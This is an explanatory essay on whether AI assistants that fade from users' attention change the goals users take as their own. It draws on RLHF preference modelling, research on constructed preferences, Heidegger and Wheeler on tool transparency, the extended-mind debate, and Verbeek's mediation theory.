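# How AI assistants that fade into use reshape the goals users think are their own

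## What does the question mean, and why does it matter for AI alignment?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts documents or carries out tasks when a user asks in ordinary language. Most assistants today run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The best-known assistant is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026, according to CTV News, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for September.

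People judge an AI assistant mostly by whether it gives them what they want, but using one may also change what they want. Philosophers of technology hold that a tool people use fluently fades from their attention while still shaping what they do and care about. Unlike a hammer, an assistant also makes many explicit suggestions.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan a cheap, quiet week by the sea in Portugal. The assistant returns a day-by-day plan that includes a cooking class on Tuesday. She hadn't thought of taking one, but she likes the idea and asks for a longer course. An hour later, she turns down a flat on the beach because it is too far from the cooking school. When a friend asks about the trip, she says she is going to Portugal to learn to cook. Nothing in the exchange was improper, but she no longer wants quite the trip she asked for, and the change began with a class the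 assistant added to the plan.

Requirements often arise this way. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) traces where the requirements in people's conversations with AI models come from. Users voice some of them under the assistant's indirect influence. In 60% of these cases, seeing something the assistant had produced made the user realise that they wanted more, or wanted something different.

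Travel planning was already like this before AI assistants. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents, and had the travellers try two AI planning tools for about half an hour each. People discovered their preferences and constraints as they looked at the options, and these kept changing. The travel agents asked questions to draw them out, while the AI tools tended to rush out an itinerary and address only what the traveller had stated. The traveller interviews date from the summer of 2024, so they are a poor guide to current assistants but a better guide to planning itself. People seldom start with a complete list of what they want, and a good travel agent also gives clients new ideas. Influencing what a user wants is therefore not, by itself, a fault in an assistant.

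### Attitudes, preferences, goals and values

"What she wants" covers several things, and experiments measure different ones.

| Term | Meaning | On the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | A person's evaluation of a particular issue or object | She thinks well of cooking holidays |
| Preference | A ranking of options by a person at a given time | She would rather have the flat near the school than the one on the beach |
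| Goal | An outcome a person pursues, together with the requirements it must meet | A week in Portugal for under €900, with a cooking class |
| Value | A broad, lasting standard by which a person ranks goals across situations | Thrift, or a liking for new experiences |

In the story, she has probably reversed her ranking of the two flats, and her goal now includes a new requirement. Her attitude to cooking holidays may be slightly more positive. Her values most likely have not changed at all, and she may have taken up the suggestion because she likes new experiences. So the claim that the assistant changed what she wants can be true of her goal but not of her values.

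Other papers draw similar distinctions. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a scheme for recording users' goals that separates the outcome a person pursues from the broader objectives behind it and from the steps towards it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) use "preference" to cover four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (a person's long-standing commitments about who to be) and values. They cite evidence that every layer changes, though on very different timescales. Hunger can alter a want within the hour, while a society's values shift largely as one generation replaces another.

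These differences affect what we can conclude from experiments. Asking people's opinion of a policy before and after they use an assistant measures an attitude, while recording which video they pick measures a preference. Neither result can be extended to goals or values without further evidence, and even attitudes do not reliably predict behaviour. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points to the long literature on the attitude-behaviour gap, the difference between what people say they prefer and what they do.

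A preference also contains less information than it seems. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call it a "thin" concept because it orders two options but leaves out the reason. Two travellers may both prefer a flat near a cooking school, one for the classes and the other for the low rent. If they were then offered a cheaper flat with no school nearby, they would choose differently. On this account, people work out their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of rankings alone is a weak guide to what someone would want in a new situation.

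### How assistants learn from human preferences

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, or as they ought to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the aim as making systems act according to our preferences, broadly construed. This is a preference-based alignment target, which defines good AI behaviour as behaviour that satisfies human preferences. Other definitions appeal to ethical and social standards, but developers have relied heavily on preferences because they can collect them in large numbers.

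The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, updated through September 2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. Developers take a model that can only continue text and train it on examples of requests with good answers. Before this stage a model may continue a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name and then run on into scraps of web text about internet gambling and plant breeders' rights.
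2. People look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. They often use a scale of five or eight points, but training commonly keeps only which answer won.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives any answer a single number.
4. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

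The reward model serves as the reward function, a rule that gives each action or outcome a number. Training pushes the system to maximise that number.

To get numbers out of choices, developers need a theory of how people choose. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected worth to the chooser. For two answers A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, this gives

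$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\beta$ stands for how reliably the person picks the answer with the higher reward. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always pick that answer. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward for A one point higher than for B, they choose A about 73% of the time. Training starts with the choices and finds the rewards that make them most likely. If someone chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday, the model treats the difference as noise around fixed rewards. The formula doesn't include the date or anything the assistant did to the person before they chose.

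Users like the woman planning her trip are usually not the people who compare answers for training. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. Ordinary users also contribute by giving a thumbs-up or choosing between two replies, but some companies use this feedback only to evaluate a model, not to train it. Her change of mind may therefore never affect training. But the same problem can arise with the people who label the data. They normally rate only the final reply in a long conversation, and by then the assistant has had several turns to influence what they are looking for.

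RLHF is also just one part of training now. Developers can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically, and AI models supply many of the comparisons that people used to make. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that human feedback may become less central for this reason, but argues that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Those are largely areas where, as with holidays, nobody can look up the right answer.

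All of this assumes that preferences exist before the assistant acts and stay fixed while it acts. Carroll and colleagues object mainly to the second assumption. They write that current techniques model a person with a single static reward function, although preferences change and AI systems can influence them, and they build a formal model of the consequences. Few people would defend the assumption of fixed preferences as literally true, and Lambert's own textbook describes human preferences as constantly drifting. Developers use the assumption as a simplification, and how much harm it does is an open question.

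### Preferences that people make on the spot

The other half of the assumption, that the preferences already exist, has been in trouble with psychologists for about fifty years. The classic evidence comes from gambling. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Players saw pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

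- a safe bet, with an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24;
- a long shot, with a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Each player first chose one and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. The players chose the two bets about equally often but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher, so these players' choices and prices implied opposite preferences.

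Slovic explains most of this by what each task draws attention to. Naming a price in money makes people give more weight to the money at stake, while choosing makes them give more weight to the odds. If he is right, reversals should be less common when the prizes aren't money, and they fell from 41% to 24% with prizes such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and tested thirteen possible flaws, including that players behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

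In "The Construction of Preference", Slovic concludes that when decisions are complex or unfamiliar, people construct their preferences as they are asked about them, rather than reading them off a "master list", and that the way they are asked affects the result. A later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference* (2006) and edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, adds that people use whatever cues are at hand, even when those cues mislead them.

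People can still have real preferences. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes two opposed schools, one that assumes preferences already exist and one that holds people construct them to fit the task. Hoeffler and Ariely write that most researchers take a position in between, that people construct preferences when they are new to a domain. A traveller on her tenth visit to the same town presumably knows which end of the beach she likes, while someone choosing a first cooking class has few existing preferences to go on.

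Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in the data that AI developers use. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, a person scored two requests for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0 for harmfulness, though the requests differed almost entirely in wording. These are extreme cases. When the same person rated equivalent prompts in different words, 71% of the pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other, so a good deal of the data seems to measure something. But the errors don't simply cancel out, because the less consistent raters were also more lenient. Removing those raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It is still unknown whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

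An assistant is in much the same position as the person asking the questions in these experiments, but with more turns and more control over what appears on the screen. Slovic recounts the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if a patient's preference forms while a doctor explains and frames the options, the doctor helps make that preference and cannot claim merely to defer to it. The July 2026 version of *Constructive Alignment* similarly argues that an AI system that helps form preferences also helps produce the signals it is trained on. A measure of satisfaction then cannot distinguish an assistant that served its user well from one that led the user to want what it offered.

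These are two different failures. The woman had no ranking of cooking classes until the assistant showed her some, so the assistant had no ranking to discover. She may well have had a ranking of flats that put the beach first, and that ranking changed.

### Three claims to test separately

The worry about assistants that fade into use combines three claims:

1. Assistants change what their users want.
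2. Users do not notice the change.
3. Fading is part of the reason.

One claim can be true without the other. The woman may know that the cooking class was the assistant's idea and be glad of it, in which case only the first claim is true of her. An assistant could also fade completely from someone's attention while they book exactly the holiday they already had in mind.

To test whether assistants change what users want, researchers need a comparison group. People's wishes shift during planning anyway, so a before-and-after difference in one user shows very little. It is better to randomly assign people to work with an assistant, without one, or with one that favors different choices. To test whether users notice the influence, researchers can measure the shift and then ask people whether the assistant affected them. This is difficult because asking draws their attention back to the assistant.

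The claim about fading is the hardest of the three to establish, because constructed preferences could also explain the change in a user's goals. The players in Las Vegas reversed their preferences when the form of the question changed, and they were not using a fluent tool. A user might likewise change her mind without noticing, simply because she had no firm view and the draft was the nearest cue. To show that fading has an effect, a study would have to keep the suggestions the same, vary how much of the user's attention the assistant occupies, and find a larger shift when it occupies less.

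It matters for alignment whether users can tell if an assistant has changed what they want. If they can, they can object, and their objections can reach the developers. If they can't, neither ratings nor complaints will reveal the problem. The right remedy also depends on the cause. If the change happens because the assistant fades into use, having it draw attention to its suggestions at the right moment should reduce the effect. If people had no settled preference to begin with, such a reminder may do little, and it might help more to have the woman write down what she wants from her week in Portugal before she sees any draft.

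## What is it for a tool to fade from attention, and can an AI assistant do so?

The idea that a tool fades in use goes back to the philosopher Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). His example is a carpenter hammering. While the work goes well, she thinks about the table she is building rather than the hammer, the nails or the bench. Heidegger called a tool in this state "ready-to-hand".

Now suppose the head of the hammer comes loose. The carpenter has to turn her attention to the hammer, which she experiences as a thing that won't do its job. Heidegger calls the hammer in this state "unready-to-hand". If she stops work and examines it as an object with a certain weight, shape and colour, it becomes "present-at-hand". Heidegger thought smooth use came first. People spend most of their time in it, and a hammer is above all something to build with.

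In 1945, the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty added a case about perception. A blind person who is used to her cane notices the kerb at its tip rather than the cane pressing against her palm. He wrote that getting used to a stick, a hat or a car is "to be transplanted into them". Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand quote this passage in *Bee-ing In the World* to show how far he took the idea. Unlike the carpenter's hammer, which is for changing the world, the cane also helps its user find out what is there.

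Some newer devices work like the cane. *The reappearing tool* (Wheeler, 2018) describes a system that turns a camera's picture into vibrations on a blind person's back or thigh. After some practice, users stop feeling the vibrations and instead perceive objects in front of them. With deliberate effort, some can feel the vibrations again, but then they stop perceiving the objects.

Philosophers usually call fading "transparency", but engineers often use the same word for explainability, the degree to which people can understand how a system works. As Wheeler points out, a tool can have either one without the other. A broken printer may take up all of a technician's attention even though she understands every part of it, while someone else may type all day on a computer without thinking about it or knowing how it works. AI tools can fade and still be very hard to explain, because even the developers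 of a large neural network often can't say why it gave a particular answer. Such a tool could still fade if it were explained better, and drawing attention to it wouldn't help people understand how it works.

### An attempt to measure fading

Heidegger described an experience that readers could compare with their own, but he ran no experiments. In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) tried to test his description by making a computer mouse malfunction.

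Six students played a game in which a dot on the screen moved away from the pointer. They had to keep the dot near the middle of the screen while counting backwards aloud in threes. About halfway through each one-minute trial, the pointer jumped around its proper position for three seconds, which made the mouse hard to control but not useless.

The researchers tracked each player's hand and analysed the small irregularities in its movement. They took the hand's sideways acceleration, added it up into a running total and cut that total into blocks of $n$ samples. In each block they removed the straight-line trend and measured the typical size of what remained, $F(n)$. Longer blocks leave larger remainders, and the exponent $\alpha$ describes how fast these grow:

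$$F(n) \propto n^{\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the irregularities are random, so knowing one doesn't help predict the next. A higher value means they are correlated over long stretches of time. Dotov and colleagues read such correlations as a sign that the hand and the mouse are working as a single system whose parts continually adjust to one another.

The researchers predicted that the correlations would disappear when the mouse malfunctioned. Instead, $\alpha$ fell during the disturbance but stayed barely above 0.5, and it recovered afterwards. They argue that a partial drop fits Heidegger's account because an unready tool is still partly usable, which is reasonable but differs from their prediction.

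Their second experiment looked at attention. This time the mouse malfunctioned for six seconds, and the researchers recorded how fast people counted. They excluded four participants, two who let the dot escape and two who stopped counting and never resumed. The remaining nine counted more slowly during the malfunction and then returned to their earlier pace.

People would slow down like this if the mouse had begun to take up their attention. But the game had also become harder, which might slow anyone's counting even if they never thought about the mouse. Dotov and colleagues acknowledge that they measured attention only indirectly. A follow-up study, *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand* (Dotov, Nie and colleagues, 2017), offers somewhat stronger evidence. When the mouse was disturbed more strongly than in the first study, people played worse but remembered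 more about features unrelated to the task. A second experiment gave the same results. Overload alone would probably have made people remember less, so some of their attention seems to have moved off the game.

The movement measure is harder to interpret. Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues had ten students in virtual-reality headsets follow a virtual bee with their gaze. At first the students could see and hear the bee, then only hear it, and then for twelve seconds the buzzing gave no clue to where it was. A closely related exponent, calculated from their tracking errors, rose from about 0.33 to 0.52 and then to 0.68, although no tool had broken. The researchers argue that when a mouse malfunctions, the person keeps interacting with it, but differently, as they try to work out what is wrong. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because one measured tracking errors and the other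 hand movements. Still, a change in this kind of exponent is not enough to show that a tool has stopped fading.

There is fair evidence, then, that a failing tool takes up attention it didn't before. But a mouse only carries out movements its user has already chosen, whereas an AI assistant also suggests what to choose.

### Wheeler's argument about smart tools

Wheeler thinks this difference should make designers wary of fading. His argument has five steps.

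1. **Smart tools can take over categorising and deciding.** A phone already stores the numbers people used to memorise, but its owner still works out whom to call and why. James Kozloski of IBM has patented a "cognitive assistant" that would monitor its owner, learn the patterns of her life and predict what information she needs. Tools like this could help to settle what sort of situation she is in and what she should do about it.
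2. **They can fade.** If the assistant put its information into her field of vision through a head-mounted display, she might act on it without noticing where it came from.
3. **Their classifications may differ from ours.** Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that a network that had learned to recognise cars would fail to recognise some of the same pictures after tiny changes that people couldn't see.
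4. **The difference can pass unnoticed.** The user will catch some mismatches. But a subtle one, for example in how she classifies other people, may guide her behaviour until it is too late to put right.
5. **If the tool counts as part of her mind, its classifications become hers.** They would have the same standing as her unconscious beliefs, and other people could judge her for acting on them.

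The altered pictures of cars are rather weak support for the third step, because researchers designed them to cause errors and a user would seldom come across one by chance. But an assistant can easily differ from its user without such pictures. There is no agreed standard for when a seaside town is "quiet", so an assistant planning a week in Portugal has to decide which towns count, and the traveller might have decided differently. Experiments would be needed to show whether she would overlook the difference, and Wheeler reports none.

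Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, later made much the same case with a shopping trolley. An existing trolley sorted products into three health categories on a display in its handle, which changed what people bought. Wheeler imagines a version that has learned its categories from data and shows them as colours. Sometimes it would class a product as healthy when the shopper, left to herself, would not. She would take home a few unhealthy snacks without noticing that she would have classed them differently. This version of the argument works whether or not the trolley is part of her mind.

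### Is a faded tool part of the mind?

The fifth step draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 proposal that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. In their best-known example, a man called Otto relies on a notebook for things that other people remember. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks it up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, then Otto too believed the museum was on 53rd Street, even before he looked.

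One objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark appeals to fading in reply, saying that Otto consults the notebook automatically, just as Inga uses her memory. In a later paper, Carter, Clark and Palermos wrote that tools that extend the mind should bypass slow, deliberate attention. Wheeler takes them to mean that a tool is part of its user's mind only while she does not notice it. He explores this view without defending it. Clark has sometimes been more cautious, and wrote in 2008 that experience is "no more than a clue".

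Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, argue that fading is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to be part of the mind. We can tell that a piston is part of an engine without asking how anything feels. If the mind is also a kind of mechanism, we should be able to identify its parts in the same way. Some researchers think that spiders and slime moulds extend their cognition into their surroundings, yet nobody knows what a spider experiences, if it experiences anything. Clark and Chalmers also set aside the fact that looking up an address feels different from remembering it, and focused on how the notebook guided Otto's behaviour.

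The most direct argument concerns a pen that breaks in the middle of a long multiplication. The person now notices the pen, but it stopped being part of the calculation because it broke, not because she noticed it. Smart and colleagues suggest that fading seemed important because it goes along with skill. We are more willing to say that someone can do long multiplication when she uses pen and paper fluently than when she struggles with the pen.

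Naeem, in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, defends the older view by changing what counts as fading. A user can notice a tool and still use it without relying on what she notices. For example, a blind person wearing the vibration device on her forehead could stand in front of a mirror and perceive the device in it, while using the device to perceive the mirror. A novice, by contrast, has to attend to the vibrations and infer that a chair is ahead. Naeem holds that the device is part of the skilled user's mind but still part of the outside world for the novice.

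This correction is useful because it shows that a tool doesn't have to be invisible to fade. It is less convincing as a reply to the piston and spider examples, because Naeem assumes that the mind ends where a person begins to experience things as objects, and Smart and colleagues deny that experience settles where the mind ends.

If Smart and colleagues are right, most of Wheeler's argument survives. A smart tool could still take over decisions, fade, classify things differently from its user and escape notice, since none of this depends on where the mind ends. But its fading would no longer be a reason to count its classifications as the user's own. Even if a tool must fade to become part of someone's mind, it may have to meet other conditions too, so fading alone would not be enough to support that conclusion.

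The dispute also matters more for whom we hold responsible than for what a tool does to people. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that a person's agency depends on her tools whether they are part of her thinking or only influence it from outside. An assistant could add a cooking class to someone's plans for Portugal through outside influence alone.

### Making the tool noticeable again

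Interface designers have often treated fading from attention as a mark of good design. One influential guide to web design is called *Don't Make Me Think*. Wheeler suggests that designers should sometimes avoid making smart tools fade when the tools help people categorise and decide.

Wheeler doesn't want tools that constantly interrupt. The architect Usman Haque has proposed buildings that hold a kind of conversation with their occupants, comparing how each understands the space. Wheeler suspects that most people don't want to argue with their technology, so he looks for something between tools that converse with their users and tools that go unnoticed. He draws a comparison with the Muzak corporation, which piped music into American workplaces to keep output steady. It played calm tunes when workers were alert and slightly livelier ones when they were tired, and it wanted them to hear the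 music without listening to it. Wheeler would like smart tools to be more like ordinary music, which attracts attention even when nothing has gone wrong.

Wheeler's practical models are road signs and the spoken directions of a map app. A driver takes in a sign without stopping, but she can still question it if she thinks Edinburgh Castle is the other way. Wheeler places such tools at the mild end of what Heidegger calls the unready-to-hand. They do not force the user to stop and work out what has gone wrong.

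The later paper also describes a device that researchers have built and tested. It clips onto a shopping trolley and scans products. The number of lights shows how far the food has travelled, and their colour shows whether it is organic. A small face shows how the shopper's choices compare with other people's. Shoppers said that the device didn't disturb them, although it slowed them down, and they checked more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy. Wheeler takes the slower pace to suggest that they could assess the device critically. They may also have checked more alternatives just to get a happier face. A tool that people notice can still put social pressure on them, so it isn't necessarily less influential than one that fades from attention.

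Spoken directions are a doubtful model for a similar reason. Telakivi and colleagues describe an imaginary taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and doesn't question its instructions as long as everything seems to be going well. She may hear all the instructions without checking them.

People also need something to check a suggestion against. A driver may have some idea of where the castle is, but the woman planning her trip had no opinion about cooking classes until the assistant suggested one. Poor explainability makes checking harder, because an interface can show her what the system recommends, but often nobody can tell her why.

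Wheeler's proposal is also meant to keep smart tools from becoming part of the mind. It would fail at this if Smart and colleagues are right, since a tool could then be part of the mind even while its user was fully aware of it. Noticeable tools would still give people a better chance to disagree.

### Which AI products fade?

Inline suggestions come closest to the hammer. An email program offers the next few words in grey, and the writer accepts them by pressing one key. She has to read the words, so they aren't invisible, but she can think about the message and not the program. The program fades in the sense that Naeem defends.

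A user of a ranked feed sees the posts but not the ranking, so she is even less likely to notice the ranking than a carpenter is to notice her hammer. The carpenter can look at the hammer whenever she likes, and she has to when it breaks. But a feed that ranks posts by a standard the user would reject may look normal, so she may never be prompted to think about the ranking.

Background agents are programs that carry out tasks, such as sorting mail or comparing flights, while the user does something else. They escape her attention too, but Heidegger was describing skilled use, whereas she has handed the job over. The practical worry is much the same, because the agent may mark a message as unimportant when she would have wanted to read it. However, an agent becomes noticeable when it reports back or asks for approval.

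Chatbots fit the account least well, because the user writes a request, waits and reads an answer that addresses her directly. Wheeler grants that an assistant people talk to, such as Siri or Alexa, is much more likely to stay visible than a head-mounted display. The philosopher Don Ihde separates tools that people look through from devices they deal with almost as another party, and chatbots mostly belong in the second group.

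Conversation can even make people think harder. Wheeler discusses an experiment by Reicherts and Rogers (2020) on software that lets non-experts turn data into charts with a few clicks. Participants thought they were talking to a program, but a hidden person was guiding their choice of chart. Reicherts and Rogers concluded that conversation suits problems that are new or open-ended, while clicking suits people who know what they are looking for. Planning a holiday is often open-ended, but the AI planners in the interviews by Sun and colleagues tended to hand the traveller a finished itinerary. An assistant that asked about her wishes would probably make her think more.

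A chatbot's user can also be fully aware of the assistant without thinking about how it selected her options. The woman going to Portugal saw the cooking class in her plan and knew the assistant had put it there. She may not have considered what else she could do on a Tuesday, or why the assistant had left it out. People overlook missing options in brochures and in conversations with human travel agents too, so this isn't fading in Heidegger's sense. For chatbots, we should therefore test the narrower claim that users notice the assistant and its suggestions but not its part in deciding which options they consider.

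## How can a tool change the ends it is used for?

Many people think a tool can't change the ends it is used for. They see all tools as neutral means to ends that people choose for themselves, just as a hammer drives whatever nail its owner picks. The opposite view is that technology determines what people want. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, associate this view with the philosopher Jacques Ellul and with Heidegger's later work. On this view, Technology "with a big T" leads people to prize efficiency and see everything as a means to something else.

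The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek rejects both views in mediation theory, which he built on the work of Don Ihde. Technological mediation is the way a technology in use shapes how people perceive the world, act in it and value things. Verbeek argues against the first view that tools affect which ends occur to people at all, and against the second that people interpret their tools and can design, use or refuse them in different ways.

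*Technology design as experimental ethics* (Verbeek, 2013) uses the design researcher Nynke Tromp's classification of how strongly and how openly tools influence people. A speed bump is a strong influence that drivers can see. A seat-belt beep is just as obvious, but drivers can ignore it. A coffee machine in a company's hallway gently encourages people to chat, and few of them wonder why they do. If an architect leaves the lift out of a building with several floors, everyone will take the stairs without being told to. An assistant that leaves an option out of a travel plan resembles the missing lift, except that its user can still ask about other options.

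These examples mostly concern behaviour, and someone who climbs the stairs may still want a lift. To show that tools change ends, mediation theorists need cases in which people come to want something different.

### Ihde's four relations

Ihde distinguished four ways in which a technology can stand between a person and the world. Rost (2026), in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, summarises them in order to apply them to language models:

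- **Embodiment:** the person perceives or acts through the tool, as a blind person does with a cane.
- **Hermeneutic** (to do with interpretation): the person reads a representation of the world, such as the number on a thermometer.
- **Alterity** (otherness): the person deals with the device almost as another party, as with a robot or a chatbot.
- **Background:** the device works unnoticed and affects the conditions in which the person acts, as lighting does.

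Tools fade most fully in embodiment and background relations. In other relations, such as reading a thermometer or talking to a robot, people are aware of the tool. A tool can therefore mediate without fading, and it could change what people want even while they are paying attention to it.

Ihde also observed that a tool amplifies some aspects of the world and reduces others. A phone call lets us hear someone across an ocean but not see their face, and a thermometer gives the temperature to the degree but doesn't measure the wind. He thought the gain and the loss always come together, so a designer can change what a tool leaves out but can't avoid leaving something out.

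### How ultrasound changes pregnancy

Verbeek's best-known example of a tool changing people's ends is the pregnancy scan. The scanner turns reflected sound into a picture, and the parents read the picture as their child. Verbeek (2008) argues in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* that in such a hermeneutic relation, where people read what a device displays, the display is already an interpretation of the world before anyone looks at it.

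On an ultrasound screen, a fetus a few centimetres long can look as big as a newborn baby, and it seems to float in empty space because the picture leaves out the mother's body. The scan can also reveal the sex, so the parents can start using a name, and many put the print in the baby album as the first photograph. Verbeek concludes that parents come to relate to the fetus as a separate person.

The scans also lead parents to see their unborn child as a patient, and partly as a set of risks. When Verbeek was writing, Dutch clinics offered every pregnant woman two scans. At the first, between the tenth and twelfth weeks, the sonographer could measure a fold at the back of the neck to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at twenty weeks, was used to look for defects ranging from heart conditions to a cleft lip. The timing mattered because abortion was legal, under certain conditions,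 until the twenty-fourth week.

Above all, Verbeek argues, the scan turns parents into decision-makers, who must choose whether to have the test and then what to do about the result. Refusing the scan is now a choice too, and other people may call it irresponsible. In Verbeek's phrase, "expecting a child" becomes "choosing a child". Even parents who want to know only the due date may find themselves searching the sonographer's face for a reaction to the neck fold.

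These choices lead to new wishes. The neck measurement gives only a probability, so parents who want certainty need amniocentesis, in which a doctor takes fluid from the womb for testing. According to Verbeek, about one in 250 of these procedures causes a miscarriage. He infers that for many parents, ruling out Down's syndrome mattered more than the risk of losing a healthy child. A couple who began by wanting a baby may now also want a definite answer, and may be willing to risk the pregnancy to get it.

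Someone who thinks tools are neutral could accept nearly all of this and say that the couple always wanted to spare their child suffering, and the scan only gave them relevant information. This seems right about many parents, whose values may not have changed. But it doesn't explain the position of parents who refuse the scan. They learn nothing from it, yet they have to answer for a decision their grandparents never faced. This new responsibility is the most persuasive part of Verbeek's case, though it shows a change in people's situation more clearly than a change in their wishes. As evidence of changed behaviour, he cites a newspaper report that the twenty-week scan appeared to increase abortions for less severe defects such as a cleft lip. He doesn't compare the wishes of parents who had scans with those of similar parents who didn't.

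He also doesn't say which direction the influence should take. Finding a defect may encourage an abortion, while seeing a tiny person on the screen may discourage one, so either a rise or a fall in abortions would fit his account equally well. Critics can make the same objection to the whole theory. Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, writes that technologies in use mediate people's moral engagement with the world "not only some, but all of the time". If every tool mediates, no observation could reveal one that doesn't, and calling an AI assistant a mediator doesn't distinguish it from any other tool.

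Verbeek embraces the theory's generality. He thinks being against technology makes about as much sense as being against gravity or language. His later paper also proposes a more modest use for the theory, as a checklist that helps designers make an educated guess about a particular product's effects. That use is reasonable, but mediation theorists have no formula for how strongly a scan will affect a parent, as physicists do for how strongly gravity will pull on an object. Each guess about a product needs its own evidence.

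As with a chatbot, people can look closely at a scan and still miss part of what it does. The parents stare at the screen but are less likely to think about how the picture is enlarged or about the body it leaves out.

### When the values change too

Parents who face new choices may still judge them by their old values. Kudina argues that tools can also change what those values mean. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) looked for such changes in online discussions of Google Glass, internet-connected glasses with a camera and a display that Google introduced in 2013.

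Google presented privacy for Glass wearers as control over their own data, and promised to "put you back in control of your technology". Van de Poel and Kudina recount that this idea of privacy was little use to the people around the wearer, who couldn't tell whether they were being filmed. They objected to the glasses on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms, and some called the device "the end of privacy as we know it". In trying to say what was wrong, people described privacy in other ways, such as the courtesy strangers show by not staring at one another and the chance to have some moments forgotten.

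The discussions show how people argued, but not what they had believed a year earlier, so some may have been putting an old concern into words for the first time. Even so, the case goes further than the ultrasound example, because the commenters were revising the standard they judged the device by.

Van de Poel and Kudina explain such changes with ideas from the American philosopher John Dewey. A new technology can create what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which something feels wrong but nobody can yet say what the problem is. People's first, unreflective reactions then clash with a general value they have brought from earlier experience, such as privacy as control over information. They start to inquire by reinterpreting the value, trying out a solution and seeing whether the unease goes away. The technology therefore changes the value indirectly, through this inquiry.

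Van de Poel and Kudina use a story about lunch to illustrate the three kinds of result the inquiry can have. Jane is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She would like to eat them all but also cares about sharing, so she decides that three slices for her and one for him would be fair, because he is less hungry. This is value dynamism if she reinterprets fairness only for this lunch. It becomes value adaptation if many people reach similar conclusions in many situations and fairness generally comes to mean giving according to need. In value emergence, a society with no idea of fair sharing would develop one after repeated quarrels over food.

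Their real cases are harder to classify. They treat the "right to be forgotten" as adaptation but admit that it could be any of the three. Since 2014, this right has let Europeans demand the removal of some online material about themselves. Its classification is uncertain partly because British law had allowed people to put some old convictions behind them since 1974. Values can also gain importance and then lose it. Health and safety seem to have mattered more to people early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but the shift partly reversed later. A change that researchers measure soon after a new technology arrives may therefore not last.

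This account applies only partly to AI assistants. Van de Poel and Kudina define values as standards that people share to some extent, and they study how societies change them, so one woman's new interest in cooking holidays would not count. The process they describe also starts with unease. People rethought privacy because Google Glass bothered them, but an assistant that fades into use and gives pleasant answers may bother nobody. They call unease one of the main routes to value change, so there may be others, but their account gives little reason to expect that smooth, satisfying use will change anyone's values unnoticed.

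If values do change with the tools, it becomes harder to say that a tool has changed them for the worse, because people would be judging it by standards it had helped to form. Kudina raises this problem, which adds to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new enough to alter easily, nobody knows what its effects will be, and by the time people know, it is too entrenched to change. Kudina and Verbeek hope that early public arguments, like those over Google Glass, can give at least a modest idea of those effects.

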